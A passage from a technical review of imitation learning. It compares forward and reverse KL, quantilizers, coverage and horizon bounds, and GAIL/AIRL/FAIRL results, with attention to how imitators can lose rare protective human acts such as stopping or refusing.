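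The bound is relative to what people do, and MIRI lists cases where that is not good enough. Quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, someone's ordinary conduct might carry a large expected harm and an equally large expected benefit, and a quantilizer could multiply the harm by ten without keeping the benefit. Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, where a factor of ten at every decision compounds.

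A likelihood-ratio bound also does not require the imitator to keep any particular human behaviour. A 0.1-quantilizer drops nine tenths of the human's probability mass, which might include every occasion on which a person would have stopped to ask.

### The price of omission

Setting $q$ to zero in the two formulas gives the smallest possible divergence for an imitator that never does something people do with probability $p$. Under reverse KL this minimum is $-\ln(1-p)$, as with the mixtures, and an imitator reaches it by keeping all other behaviour in proportion. An imitator with a reverse KL of 0.5 nats may therefore have dropped something that 39% of people do, and one with 0.01 nats something that 1% of people do.

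Forward KL gives an infinite penalty for omitting a behaviour completely, but this penalty never applies to a network whose output layer gives every action some probability. Such a network can still make a behaviour a hundred times too rare and incur only a modest penalty.

| Human frequency | Reverse KL, never does it | Forward KL, does it a hundredth as often | Forward KL, never does it |
|---|---|---|---|
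| 10% | 0.105 | 0.37 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.036 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | infinite |

In practice, losing a behaviour increases forward KL three to four times as much as reverse KL, and both increases are proportional to how common the behaviour is. If 1% of people show a behaviour, an imitator with a forward KL of 0.01 nats must show it with a probability of at least 0.16%. At 0.5 nats, the imitator could show it less than once in $10^{24}$ times.

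Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove a similar limit for all behaviours together. They define the coverage profile as the share of human behaviour to which the model gives less than or equal to $1/N$ of its true probability, and show that

$$\text{share under-covered by a factor } N\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator})}{\ln(N/e)}\qquad\text{for } N\ge e.$$

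With $N=100$ and a forward KL of 0.01 nats, at most 0.28% of what people do can be a hundred times too rare. At 0.5 nats, the limit is 14%. This is an advantage of forward KL, since a small reverse KL gives no such guarantee for any rare behaviour. But the 0.28% can consist of any behaviours, including those that prevent accidents. A falling loss also does not guarantee better coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the KL fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse.

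The protection also depends on the rare act being in the records. Chen and colleagues consider an act with probability $p$ and $n$ recorded decisions. If $n$ is no more than about $1/p$, there is a substantial chance that the act never appears, and the policy that best fits the data then gives it probability zero. The true forward KL is then infinite, but the training loss does not show this. This happens even when the human policy is realizable. Chen and colleagues want models that can find a good answer among many attempts, so they can reasonably treat the missing probability as small, but it may be the part that matters when the rare act is a safety precaution.

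### Rare protective acts

Ke and colleagues prefer an imitator that copies one side of the obstacle because they claim, more broadly, that this kind of failure is "predictable and safe" for "many tasks". The claim is convincing for the obstacle, where left and right are substitutes and an imitator that has lost one can use the other. But stopping, refusing and asking for help are often not substitutes for carrying on, and an imitator that omits them carries on more often than people do.

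How much harm this causes depends on why people perform the protective act. Suppose drivers stop 5% of the time at some point in the road. If the stops come from a cautious minority, and are no more frequent when the road is blocked than when it is clear, an imitator that never stops will hit blockages only about 5% more often than people do.

Now suppose the road is blocked 5% of the time, and drivers see the blockage and stop in 99.9% of those cases. The imitator's camera cannot tell a blocked road from a clear one. People drive into the blockage once in 20,000 approaches, while an imitator that never stops does so once in 20, a thousand times as often. Given only what the camera shows, the reverse KL is still 0.051 nats, almost the same as for the cautious minority, and the imitator gives no action more than 1.06 times its human probability. So even a likelihood-ratio bound doesn't prevent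 these collisions if it applies only to action probabilities given the imitator's own inputs. If the probabilities are instead conditioned on what a driver who can see the whole road knows, the reverse KL rises to 0.345 nats and the likelihood ratio to 1,000. Both measures can therefore reveal the problem, but only when they are computed with the information people acted on.

A protective act can also be common where it matters but rare overall. Suppose one request in a thousand to a chatbot is dangerous, and people would refuse 90% of those. Never refusing raises reverse KL by 2.3 nats on a dangerous request, but by only 0.0023 nats averaged over all requests. Cutting the refusal rate from 90% to 1% raises forward KL by 3.8 nats on dangerous requests, but by only 0.0038 nats on average. Someone who watches only the average loss could easily miss either change.

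Dropping a rare behaviour can also remove the protection that comes from many people acting independently. If 1% of people would report a fault and a hundred people come across it independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 63%. If an imitator has dropped this behaviour, a hundred copies of it will never report the fault, though each copy differs from a typical person by only 0.01 nats of reverse KL.

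These examples do not make forward KL safe. An imitator trained with it may still stop sometimes but put excess probability on harmful actions, and when the camera cannot see the blockage, the imitator cannot learn to stop at the right moment under any loss. As a partial remedy, Ke and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for breaking constraints that the demonstrator is known to respect, such as not hitting obstacles. A designer could also match the human rates of stopping, refusing and asking for help. These rates would have to match separately in dangerous situations, because an imitator that stops at random 5% of the time has the right overall rate but still hits 95% of the blockages.

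### What finite records can certify

All these limits assume the loss is known. In practice, someone has to bound it from a finite set of human records, which works much better for some losses than for others.

Forward KL is the easiest KL to bound. The held-out log loss is the average of $-\ln q(a\mid s)$ over human decisions kept out of training, and its expected value is the forward KL plus the entropy of the human choices. For discrete actions the entropy is never negative, so the expected log loss is an upper bound on the forward KL. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) treats forward KL as calculable from demonstrations. Chen and colleagues point out that, strictly, one can estimate only this upper bound, because the human probabilities are unknown. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the entropy can be negative, so the expected log loss can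 be lower than the forward KL.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the sampling error. If the imitator gives every action a probability of at least $e^{-F}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average over $N$ independent held-out samples is within

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true log loss. With a minimum probability of one in a million, a million held-out decisions and 99% confidence, that is about 0.022 nats. If the measured log loss is 0.60 nats, the forward KL is almost certainly below 0.63, which limits the one-in-a-million event to about 46%. The true forward KL may be far smaller, with most of the 0.60 nats coming from ordinary variety in what people do, but the test cannot tell.

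Subtracting the entropy would need a reliable lower bound on it, and McAllester and Stratos prove that no method can guarantee a large one without assumptions about the distribution. With a million samples, a method can certify at most about 33 nats, except with a probability of about 2%. The news articles in one of their datasets average 296 words, so at even one nat per word an article would have an entropy of nearly 300 nats, most of which could not be subtracted. For single decisions, no positive lower bound is possible if no situation occurs twice in the records, because the data are then equally compatible with people who choose at random and people who always do the same thing in the same situation.

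Reverse KL has no counterpart to the log loss. Ke and colleagues note that without assumptions the only valid upper bound from a finite sample is infinity, because the imitator may be doing something that people never do. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2016) proves that when a KL is estimated from samples of both distributions, every estimator has infinite worst-case expected squared error, even with only two possible actions and however many samples it uses. Estimation becomes possible if the likelihood ratio has a known upper bound $u$. Applied to reverse KL, the paper's result then requires a number of human samples that grows in proportion to $u$ and almost in proportion to the number of possible actions. But a bound on that ratio is itself the stronger safety guarantee, so anyone entitled to assume it has little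 need of the reverse KL to bound rare harms.

Other theorems about reverse KL need similar assumptions. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds the reverse KL of behaviour cloning when the imitator mixes the recorded frequencies with a smoothing distribution. With $A$ possible actions and $N$ records of a situation, the smoothing distribution has weight $A/(N+A)$, and the bound includes that weight times the KL from the smoothing distribution to the expert. Suppose there are ten actions, a thousand records and uniform smoothing, and people take one action once in a million times and the other nine equally often. The smoothing term is then only about 0.01 nats, but the imitator takes the rare action about once in a thousand times, even if the records don't contain it. If people never take that action, the term is infinite. Calculating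 the term requires knowing how often people take the actions that are missing from the records.

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies a student model that may be unable to match its teacher. It proves that a learner can find a student whose reverse KL is within a certain factor of the best in the class, plus an error that shrinks with more data. The learner needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which a human demonstrator cannot report. The proofs also assume either that a student's reverse KL is not concentrated in a few extreme runs, or that no student makes any run more than $e^B$ times as likely as the teacher does. The factor in the guarantee grows only in proportion to $B$, so $B=20$ is tolerable for learning, but it is worthless as a limit on harm because it allows a student to make a harmful run $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely as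 the teacher does.

Ke and colleagues point out that moments can be measured because they are averages over samples, but these averages have sampling error. With a million human records, a general bound for a function with values between zero and one has an error of 0.0016 at 99% confidence, which is 1,600 times the frequency of the one-in-a-million event. Counting the event directly is more precise but still not precise enough. There is a 37% chance that a million records contain no example of it, and estimating its frequency to within about 10% takes around 100 million records. McAllester and Stratos use the more general fact that an event with probability $1/N$ or less is missing from $N$ samples at least a quarter of the time.

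If the designer can recognize the event, testing the imitator directly is often better than comparing it with people. If the event never occurs in a million independent test runs, $q$ is below three in a million with 95% confidence. For that event, this bound is tighter than any KL bound in the table, and it requires no human records. But testing covers only events that somebody has thought to look for, in situations that resemble the tests.

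Records alone cannot certify a likelihood-ratio bound either. Showing that $q$ is at most ten times $p$ requires a positive lower bound on $p$, and the records provide none for an action that does not appear in them. But one can build the bound into the system. If ten people independently propose an action and a machine picks one of the ten proposals, no action can have more than ten times its human probability, because at least one person has to propose it. This requires ten people for every decision. If an imitator makes the proposals instead, the factor of ten multiplies any excess probability the imitator gives an action. Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, reduce the need for people with an imitator that underestimates the probability of every action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator what to do.

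## Theorems on long tasks

A driver makes thousands of decisions on one trip, and each one affects the situations that follow. An imitator that makes small errors can drift into situations the human records don't cover, where it may make larger errors. How fast the total error grows with the horizon $T$ depends on the loss and on whether error is measured as lost performance or as departures from what people do.

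### Human situations and the imitator's situations

Let $P$ be the distribution of complete runs when people act, and $Q$ the distribution when the imitator acts. The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of factors: the chance of each action, and the chance that the world then produces the next situation. The world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so its factors cancel in the ratio of $P$ to $Q$. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

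$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s_t))\big],$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

By the KL chain rule, forward KL over a whole task is exactly the sum of the errors at each step in situations that people reach, while reverse KL is the sum in situations that the imitator reaches.

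Suppose people drift onto the verge once in a thousand trips, and the imitator does so once per trip on average. Once there, people steer back 99% of the time and otherwise carry on, while the imitator steers back only 1% of the time. The KL for that one decision is 4.5 nats in either direction. Over a whole trip, it adds 4.5 nats to the reverse KL but only 0.0045 to the forward KL, because people are rarely on the verge. If people never drift onto the verge, the imitator's behaviour there has no effect on forward KL. A network trained on ordinary driving may still generalize well and steer back, but nothing in the loss makes it do so, however many human records there are.

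Conversely, reverse KL ignores situations that people reach but the imitator doesn't. This matters less while the imitator avoids those situations, but another car might force it into one.

### A small error at every decision

Suppose that at each decision the imitator has a 0.1% chance of doing something people never do. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance that it does so at least once is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

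The forward KL is 0.001 nats per decision, which would look excellent in a test of single decisions. By the chain rule, it adds up to 1 nat per run, and the earlier limit on the probability of a single event is then the same 63%. Keeping that probability below 1% per run would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 decisions.

Likelihood ratios can grow much faster. If the imitator gives no action more than 1.01 times its human probability, a run of 1,000 decisions can be about 21,000 times as likely under the imitator as under the human policy. If humans take a particular harmful action with probability at most one in a million in every situation, the imitator takes it in at most about 0.1% of these runs. The factor of 21,000 matters for harms that take many steps, such as a long plan in which each step is ordinary on its own.

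How much harm a departure does depends on what happens next. If the car has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each decision and can never get back, it spends on average 37% of a 1,000-decision run off the road. If it always returns after one step, it spends about 0.1% of the run off the road. The chance of leaving the road at least once is 63% in both cases. Most theorems about long tasks bound *lost reward*, which is the human's average total score minus the imitator's. Recovery greatly reduces lost reward when the score depends on time spent on the road. It doesn't help when the departure is itself the harm, as when a software agent publishes a private file.

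### Three kinds of moments

Swamy and colleagues derive bounds on lost reward for matching rewards, off-policy action values and on-policy action values. For the two kinds of action value, write $R^{q}(s,a)$ for the total reward that follows action $a$ if the imitator acts afterwards, and $R^{p}(s,a)$ for the total if a human does. Lost reward then equals each of the following:

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim P}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}R^{q}(s_t,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}R^{q}(s_t,a)\Big],$$

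$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}R^{p}(s_t,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}R^{p}(s_t,a)\Big].$$

The first expression, used in off-policy matching, measures how much is lost by switching to the imitator for good in situations from human runs. The second, used in on-policy matching, measures how much is lost when the imitator takes one action before a human takes over, in situations from the imitator's runs. The two KLs also differ in whose situations they use.

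Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap over the moment class that remains after training, averaged over decisions, with all functions scaled to a common range. The table gives the bounds and their values for $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $T=1{,}000$, ignoring constant factors.

| Moments | Lost reward is at most of order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | $\varepsilon T$ | 0.1 |
| Off-policy action values | $\varepsilon T^2$ | 100 |
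| On-policy action values | $\varepsilon HT$ | 0.1 to 100 |

Here $H$ is the *recoverability constant*. It is an upper bound on how much any single action can change the total reward, compared with the human's usual choice, if the human takes over afterwards. Roughly, it is the number of steps the human needs to repair the worst mistake.

Two small problems show where the differences come from. In CLIFF, one wrong action drops the imitator into a place it can never leave, and it loses a point for every remaining step. Suppose it falls at the first decision in 10% of runs. Off-policy matching measures error only on human runs, where nobody falls, so it averages a 10% error on one decision with no error on the other 999. The result is 0.0001, but the imitator loses about 100 points per run. Reward matching would also count the time spent at the bottom, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 would allow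 a fall in only about one run in 10,000.

In LOOP, the imitator can wander into a state that the demonstrations never include and keep making mistakes there, but a human in that state would go straight back. The recoverability constant is therefore 1, and on-policy matching gives a bound of order $\varepsilon T$. In CLIFF, an imitator that has fallen cannot recover, even if a human answers every query. The constant is therefore about $T$, and the bound returns to $\varepsilon T^2$. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems like this, a fixed rate of disagreement with the human leads to a loss that grows with $T^2$. To keep the loss linear in $T$, the imitator would have to make mistakes less often as the task got longer.

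Reward matching has the best bound without needing a human to answer queries, but it can require an exponentially harder search. If two actions are possible at each of 30 decisions and each choice leads to a new state, there are about a billion possible runs. Off-policy matching only has to choose between two actions at each of 30 given states.

These guarantees assume that the policy class contains the human policy, so the smallest possible gap is zero. If the class doesn't contain it, the inequalities still hold for whichever policy training finds, but $\varepsilon$ can't fall below the smallest gap in the class. If that gap is 0.001 and the task has 1,000 decisions, the reward bound is about 1 point. The off-policy bound is about 1,000 points, which is useless if each decision is worth at most one point.

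The minimum also depends on the moment class. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a drone that learns from a pilot who flies around trees on either side. As with the car and the obstacle, matching the average action makes the drone crash. On-policy data doesn't prevent this, because even if the pilot labels the situations that the drone itself reaches, the loss still favors the average action. If the moments instead reflect whether the drone swerves, regardless of the side, it gets through the forest.

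### When the policy class contains the human policy

Researchers long believed that behaviour cloning must lose reward in proportion to $T^2$, because a mistake early in a run can spoil everything after it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this belief is too pessimistic when the human policy is realizable and training uses the usual log loss. They measure the distance between complete runs by squared Hellinger distance,

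$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\text{runs}}\Big(\sqrt{P(\text{run})}-\sqrt{Q(\text{run})}\Big)^2,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same run. Unlike KL, it is never infinite. For a class of $|\Pi|$ policies and $N$ recorded runs, behaviour cloning satisfies

$$D_H^2(P,Q)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The horizon does not appear. With a million policies, 10,000 recorded runs and 99% confidence, the limit is 0.0037, and an event that people never cause can then happen in at most 0.37% of the imitator's runs, whether a run has ten decisions or ten thousand.

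The CLIFF example helps explain the difference from the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound. An imitator that falls at the first decision in 10% of runs has an error per decision, averaged over the run, that shrinks as the run gets longer. But the log loss summed over the run rises by $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105 nats, whatever the length.

The horizon can still matter in other ways. If the imitator learns a separate rule for each decision, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. If each decision can earn a point, the number of records needed to limit lost reward to a given amount grows linearly with $T$ for people who always act the same way, and can grow quadratically for people whose actions vary. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, on-policy queries bring no improvement in general.

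Their theorem first bounds distance from human conduct, then lost reward. The two are closely related in tasks such as writing text, where each situation includes everything that came before. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies total variation to complete runs, where it equals the largest lost reward over every way of scoring a run from 0 to 1. A bound on lost reward therefore also limits distance from human conduct if it covers every such score, but it may not limit that distance much if it covers only one score or a small class of them.

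The people in the records also make slips, which a good imitator will copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an imitator that should do what the expert would do without these slips. It proves that the number of recorded runs the imitator needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. If an expert slips in 1% of decisions, only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 decisions has no slips. The growth is only polynomial if the imitator can ask the same fallible expert for advice in the situations it reaches, at least when the rate and type of slips are known. Slips and misspecification are two possible reasons why on-policy methods often do better in practice.

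*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows that moment matching can do badly even in the realizable case. Consider a version of their example in which the first decision settles where the person spends the rest of the run. People always take the green action, which leads to either of two places with equal probability. A red action always leads to the second place. In 625 recorded runs, 52% could easily end up in the second place by chance. An imitator that matches the recorded averages can reproduce this 52% by taking the red action 4% of the time, although no human ever took it. Behaviour cloning avoids this error because it just copies the green action.

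Behaviour cloning does worse in other problems because it may not have learned what to do in a state missing from the records, while moment matching can learn to return to recorded states. The paper also proposes replay estimation, which repeats recorded human actions in a simulator to average out such accidents before matching. The worst-case lost reward in simple problems for $T=100$, ignoring constant factors and the number of states, is as follows.

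| Recorded runs $N$ | Behaviour cloning, $T^2/N$ | Matching recorded averages, $T/\sqrt N$ | Replay estimation, smaller of $T^{3/2}/N$ and $T/\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The $T^2$ for behaviour cloning is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result, because the policies here can use a different rule at every step. Moment matching is the better of the two older methods up to about $T^2$ runs, and behaviour cloning is better beyond that.

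### When the policy class does not contain the human policy

Rohatgi and colleagues ask how close an imitator can get to the best policy in the class when none of them matches people. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2(P,\hat Q)\le C\cdot\min_{Q}D_H^2(P,Q)+\text{sampling error},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the distribution of runs from the trained imitator and the minimum is over the policy class. For ordinary behaviour cloning, they prove that $C$ grows in proportion to the horizon, even with unlimited data. By contrast, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, prove that the factor is a constant, as close to 1 as one likes, if both sides of the inequality use the forward KL between complete runs.

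Both results can be true because the best policy by one measure can be poor by the other. Suppose people always take the same action in each situation, a run has 1,000 decisions, and the class contains two policies. Policy F copies people perfectly except in fog, which affects 1% of runs. In fog, it chooses between the human action and another one with equal probability at every decision. Policy S departs from the human action in 0.5% of decisions, regardless of weather.

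| | F (lost in fog) | S (occasional slips) |
|---|---|---|
| Average departures per run | 5 | 5 |
| Runs with at least one departure | 1% | 99.3% |
| Forward KL of a run (nats) | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.02 | 1.84 |

Behaviour cloning with enough data picks S, which has the lowest forward KL in the class, so the factor under KL is 1. Under squared Hellinger distance, S is 92 times as far from people as F is. Forward KL penalizes F for all 1,000 coin tosses in a foggy run, while Hellinger distance and total variation stop increasing once a run is clearly different from anything people do. Reverse KL is infinite for both policies, so it can't distinguish them.

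Xu and colleagues call the growth with the horizon a "metric-induced artifact". This fairly describes why the two theorems differ, but the difference between F and S is real. If one departure from human conduct is enough to cause harm, F is much safer, because it departs in only 1% of runs. If harm takes a long series of bad decisions, S may be safer, because it almost never makes more than about 20 departures in a run, while F makes around 500 in the fog. The average number of departures, which a moment-matching loss might use, is the same for both.

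*Learning When to Stop* (2026) takes the first view. It measures misspecification by the chance that a policy deviates from a deterministic expert at any point in a run, and its guarantees weaken gradually as that chance rises. These guarantees bound how the policy behaves, and a policy gets no credit for recovering after a deviation.

Other training methods might choose F. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method that compares complete runs achieves a constant $C$, so the records contain enough information, but the method takes too much computation to use with large policy classes. They also prove that no method that minimizes a separate loss at each decision can avoid a factor proportional to $T$ in the worst case. But in the example behind that proof, the best policy's squared distance is only $2^{-T}$, so at 100 decisions it would still be far too small to matter if it were a hundred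 times larger. The result for ordinary behaviour cloning is more worrying, because it also holds when the best policy's error is large enough to notice.

Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of $T$. This does not rule out a factor of $\sqrt T$. For one simple kind of model with two possible actions, learning blocks of $K$ decisions together reduces the factor to $T/K$, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

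Under KL, the error can still grow with the horizon even though the factor is constant. If the best policy in the class has a forward KL of 0.001 nats at each decision, the chain rule gives 0.01 nats for ten decisions and 1 nat for a thousand. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to turn this into a limit on lost reward when a complete run is scored from 0 to 1. The limit is 0.07 for ten decisions and 0.71 for a thousand, and beyond 2,000 decisions it exceeds the reward's full range. They also prove that the sampling error under KL must grow with the horizon. More records reduce the sampling error but not the 0.001 nats per decision.

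### The assumption behind the KL bound

Xu and colleagues assume that

$$\ln\frac{p(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}\le G$$

for every situation, every action and every policy in the class. If any policy in the class gives zero probability to something people do, no finite $G$ satisfies this. The theorem therefore excludes classes in which an imitator could drop a behaviour completely, even if training would never choose that imitator. The bandit policy that always takes $a$ when people take $a$ and $b$ equally often is one example.

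The assumption can also hold with a $G$ too large to be useful. In the obstacle example, a narrow bell curve over the left turns gives so little probability to a typical right turn that the log ratio there is about 31. The sampling error is proportional to $G$, so a log ratio of 31 needs about 31 times as many records as a log ratio of 1 to reach the same error. Language models are less extreme, since $G$ is at most 13.8 if a model gives every possible next word a probability of at least one in a million.

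A designer can make the assumption hold by reserving 0.1% of the probability at each decision for an action picked uniformly at random. Every behaviour then has a nonzero probability, so none is dropped entirely. But this adds excess probability at every step, and the imitator has a 63% chance of acting at random at least once in 1,000 decisions.

Rohatgi and colleagues remove the need for a bounded ratio by mixing human probabilities into the training loss and leaving the final imitator unmixed. Like reverse KL, their method requires the human probabilities, so it is practical only in distillation.

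For reverse KL, Liu and colleagues use the opposite likelihood-ratio assumption, under which the student may drop behaviours but may not invent runs that the teacher never produces. They argue that this better suits a limited student, which can concentrate on the teacher behaviour it can reproduce. The $B$ in their guarantee, the logarithm of the allowed ratio, can itself grow in proportion to $T$ if the limit applies to each decision.

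### Which mistakes are costly

An imitator that cannot match people has to make some mistakes, and human records often cannot show which ones matter. Suppose two policies each take a wrong turn in 1% of runs, one into a lay-by and the other off a cliff. If people never take either turn, the policies have the same forward KL. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that the learner must therefore interact with the environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes lead to further ones. A clumsy robot may do best to avoid a narrow path that people walk easily, but it can only discover this by trying the path, either in reality or in a simulator.

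One method works with few records. It loses at most 3 × *d* × the effective horizon in reward, plus sampling error, where *d* is the difference between the best policy and the human in how often each situation and action occurs together. The method is impractical for neural networks because it has to know how the world responds to every action and compare every pair of policies.

Without further assumptions, no method can always find a good policy with a reasonable amount of interaction. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound for classes of up to $2^T$ policies, where $T$ is the number of decisions. A learner needs about as many queries as there are policies, even if it can ask an expert for the value of any action. With 30 decisions, that can mean a billion queries. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that such an expert can help greatly when the expert's policy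 is in the class, but gives no better statistical guarantee when it isn't.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose the extra assumption that, in the situations people reach and for every reward under consideration, the policy class can improve on the current policy almost as much as an unrestricted choice of actions could. The reward lost to misspecification is then at most $T$ times the remaining shortfall. Their reset-based training algorithm, GUITAR, achieves this linear bound without an exponential search.

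A learner that interacts with its environment can still choose a bad policy if it judges one policy on runs generated by another. Liu and colleagues construct a task with two decisions and two policies. The bad policy often enters a situation that the good policy almost never enters but would handle very badly. If training starts with the bad policy, its runs often include that situation, so the good policy looks worse and training never switches to it. Common on-policy losses have this problem. Liu and colleagues correct it by giving less weight to situations that the policy being evaluated would rarely reach.

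They also show that recorded teacher runs can give an equally good guarantee for reverse KL, without the student acting, if the teacher's full probabilities are available and the loss from each run is capped. Their assumptions imply that the student never goes anywhere the teacher could not have gone, which excludes a robot that falls where no person would. The result therefore does not contradict the argument for interaction in such cases.

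Espinosa-Dice and colleagues bound the lost reward, and they chose an assumption that does not require the imitator to take the same actions as people. Their example is a humanoid robot that learns from people dunking a basketball but cannot jump high enough to dunk. They hope it would learn a layup instead. The layup may lose no reward if the reward is for getting the ball into the basket, but if the demonstrators only ever dunked, all the probability the robot gives to the layup is excess probability.

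## Experiments with simulated robots and human driving data

An experiment can show which loss leaves the safer errors only if the demonstrator's policy lies outside the imitator's policy class, so that some error is unavoidable. For questions about human conduct, the demonstrator should also be a person. Most published comparisons of these losses on control tasks do not clearly meet either condition. Their demonstrators are policies trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), often with the same kind of network as the imitator.

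### Why adversarial methods beat behaviour cloning

In the late 2010s, adversarial methods such as GAIL scored much higher than behaviour cloning when only a few demonstrations were available. This was puzzling because both reproduce the expert exactly at their optimum. To explain the gap, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) described each method by the divergence it minimizes.

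| Method | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | actions, in the expert's situations | forward KL |
| DAgger | actions, in situations from the expert and earlier imitators | forward KL |
| GAIL | pairs of situation and action | Jensen–Shannon, with an entropy bonus |
| AIRL | pairs of situation and action | reverse KL |
| FAIRL | pairs of situation and action | forward KL |

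The paper introduced FAIRL, a forward KL version of the existing method AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning). AIRL and GAIL differ from behaviour cloning in two ways. They match the situations that the expert reaches as well as the expert's actions, and they use divergences that tend to fit one peak. FAIRL shares only the first difference, so if it also beat behaviour cloning, the direction of the KL could not be the main reason AIRL and GAIL do better.

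Building FAIRL took some work. In the usual adversarial recipe for forward KL, with a perfect discriminator and a single situation, the reward that the discriminator supplies for action $a$ is $p(a)/q(a)$. The imitator's average reward is then

$$\sum_a q(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}=\sum_a p(a)=1,$$

whatever the imitator does, as long as it gives every expert action some probability. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the policy gets no training signal. They replace the reward with $\frac{p}{q}\ln\frac{q}{p}$, whose average is exactly minus the forward KL.

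That conclusion is too strong, and the replacement also has a problem. Suppose the expert chooses $a$ and $b$ equally often, while the imitator chooses $a$ 40% of the time and $b$ 60%.

| Reward | For $a$ (underused) | For $b$ (overused) | Imitator's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.223 | −0.182 | −0.020 |
| Usual recipe for forward KL | 1.250 | 0.833 | 1 |
| FAIRL | −0.279 | 0.152 | −0.020 |

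Reinforcement learning treats the rewards as fixed while it updates the policy, so it moves probability towards the action with the higher reward. Under the usual recipe this is $a$, as it should be. For a small change $\mathrm{d}q$ in the imitator's probabilities, the change in average reward is

$$\sum_a \mathrm{d}q(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}=\sum_a p(a)\,\mathrm{d}\ln q(a)=-\,\mathrm{d}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

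so a small step that raises the reward also lowers the forward KL. The constant average means only that the reward cannot show progress once the discriminator has caught up. FAIRL's reward has an informative average but is higher for $b$, so a small step with a perfect discriminator would take the imitator further from the expert.

Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that this reward is strongly negative where the expert has much more probability than the imitator, highest where the imitator has somewhat more than the expert, and close to zero where the imitator has vastly more. For an action that the imitator takes a thousand times as often as the expert, FAIRL's reward is 0.007 and AIRL's is −6.9. The researchers interpret FAIRL's pattern of rewards as making the imitator cover the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards. They also believe that training worked because they clipped the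 discriminator's output, penalized its gradient and tuned the entropy bonus. FAIRL's scores may therefore be due as much to those adjustments as to forward KL.

### Scores on four simulated bodies

The tests used four simulated robots that learn to move: HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker and Hopper. The demonstrations came from policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards randomness as well as success. Ghasemipour and colleagues gave each method 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth decision, and ran it with three random seeds. The table gives average scores when the imitator samples its actions.

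| Demonstrations | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Behaviour cloning | −126 | 19 | 1,293 | 764 |
| 4 | AIRL | 7,377 | 4,598 | 3,846 | 2,561 |
| 4 | FAIRL | 7,453 | 5,525 | 4,225 | 3,061 |
| 32 | Behaviour cloning | 302 | 94 | 578 | 1,135 |
| 32 | AIRL | 7,061 | 4,406 | 4,284 | 2,524 |
| 32 | FAIRL | 7,522 | 5,442 | 4,764 | 3,415 |

Both adversarial methods beat behaviour cloning in every case, and the difference between the two is small in comparison. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that most of this advantage comes from matching the situations the expert encounters. Their DAgger result is better evidence for this, given the doubts about FAIRL's reward. Like behaviour cloning, DAgger uses forward KL on actions, but it does so in situations the imitator reaches. It scored 6,646, 6,011, 4,071 and 2,962 on the four bodies. However, the expert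 could label up to 1.6 million situations during training, which gave DAgger a large advantage.

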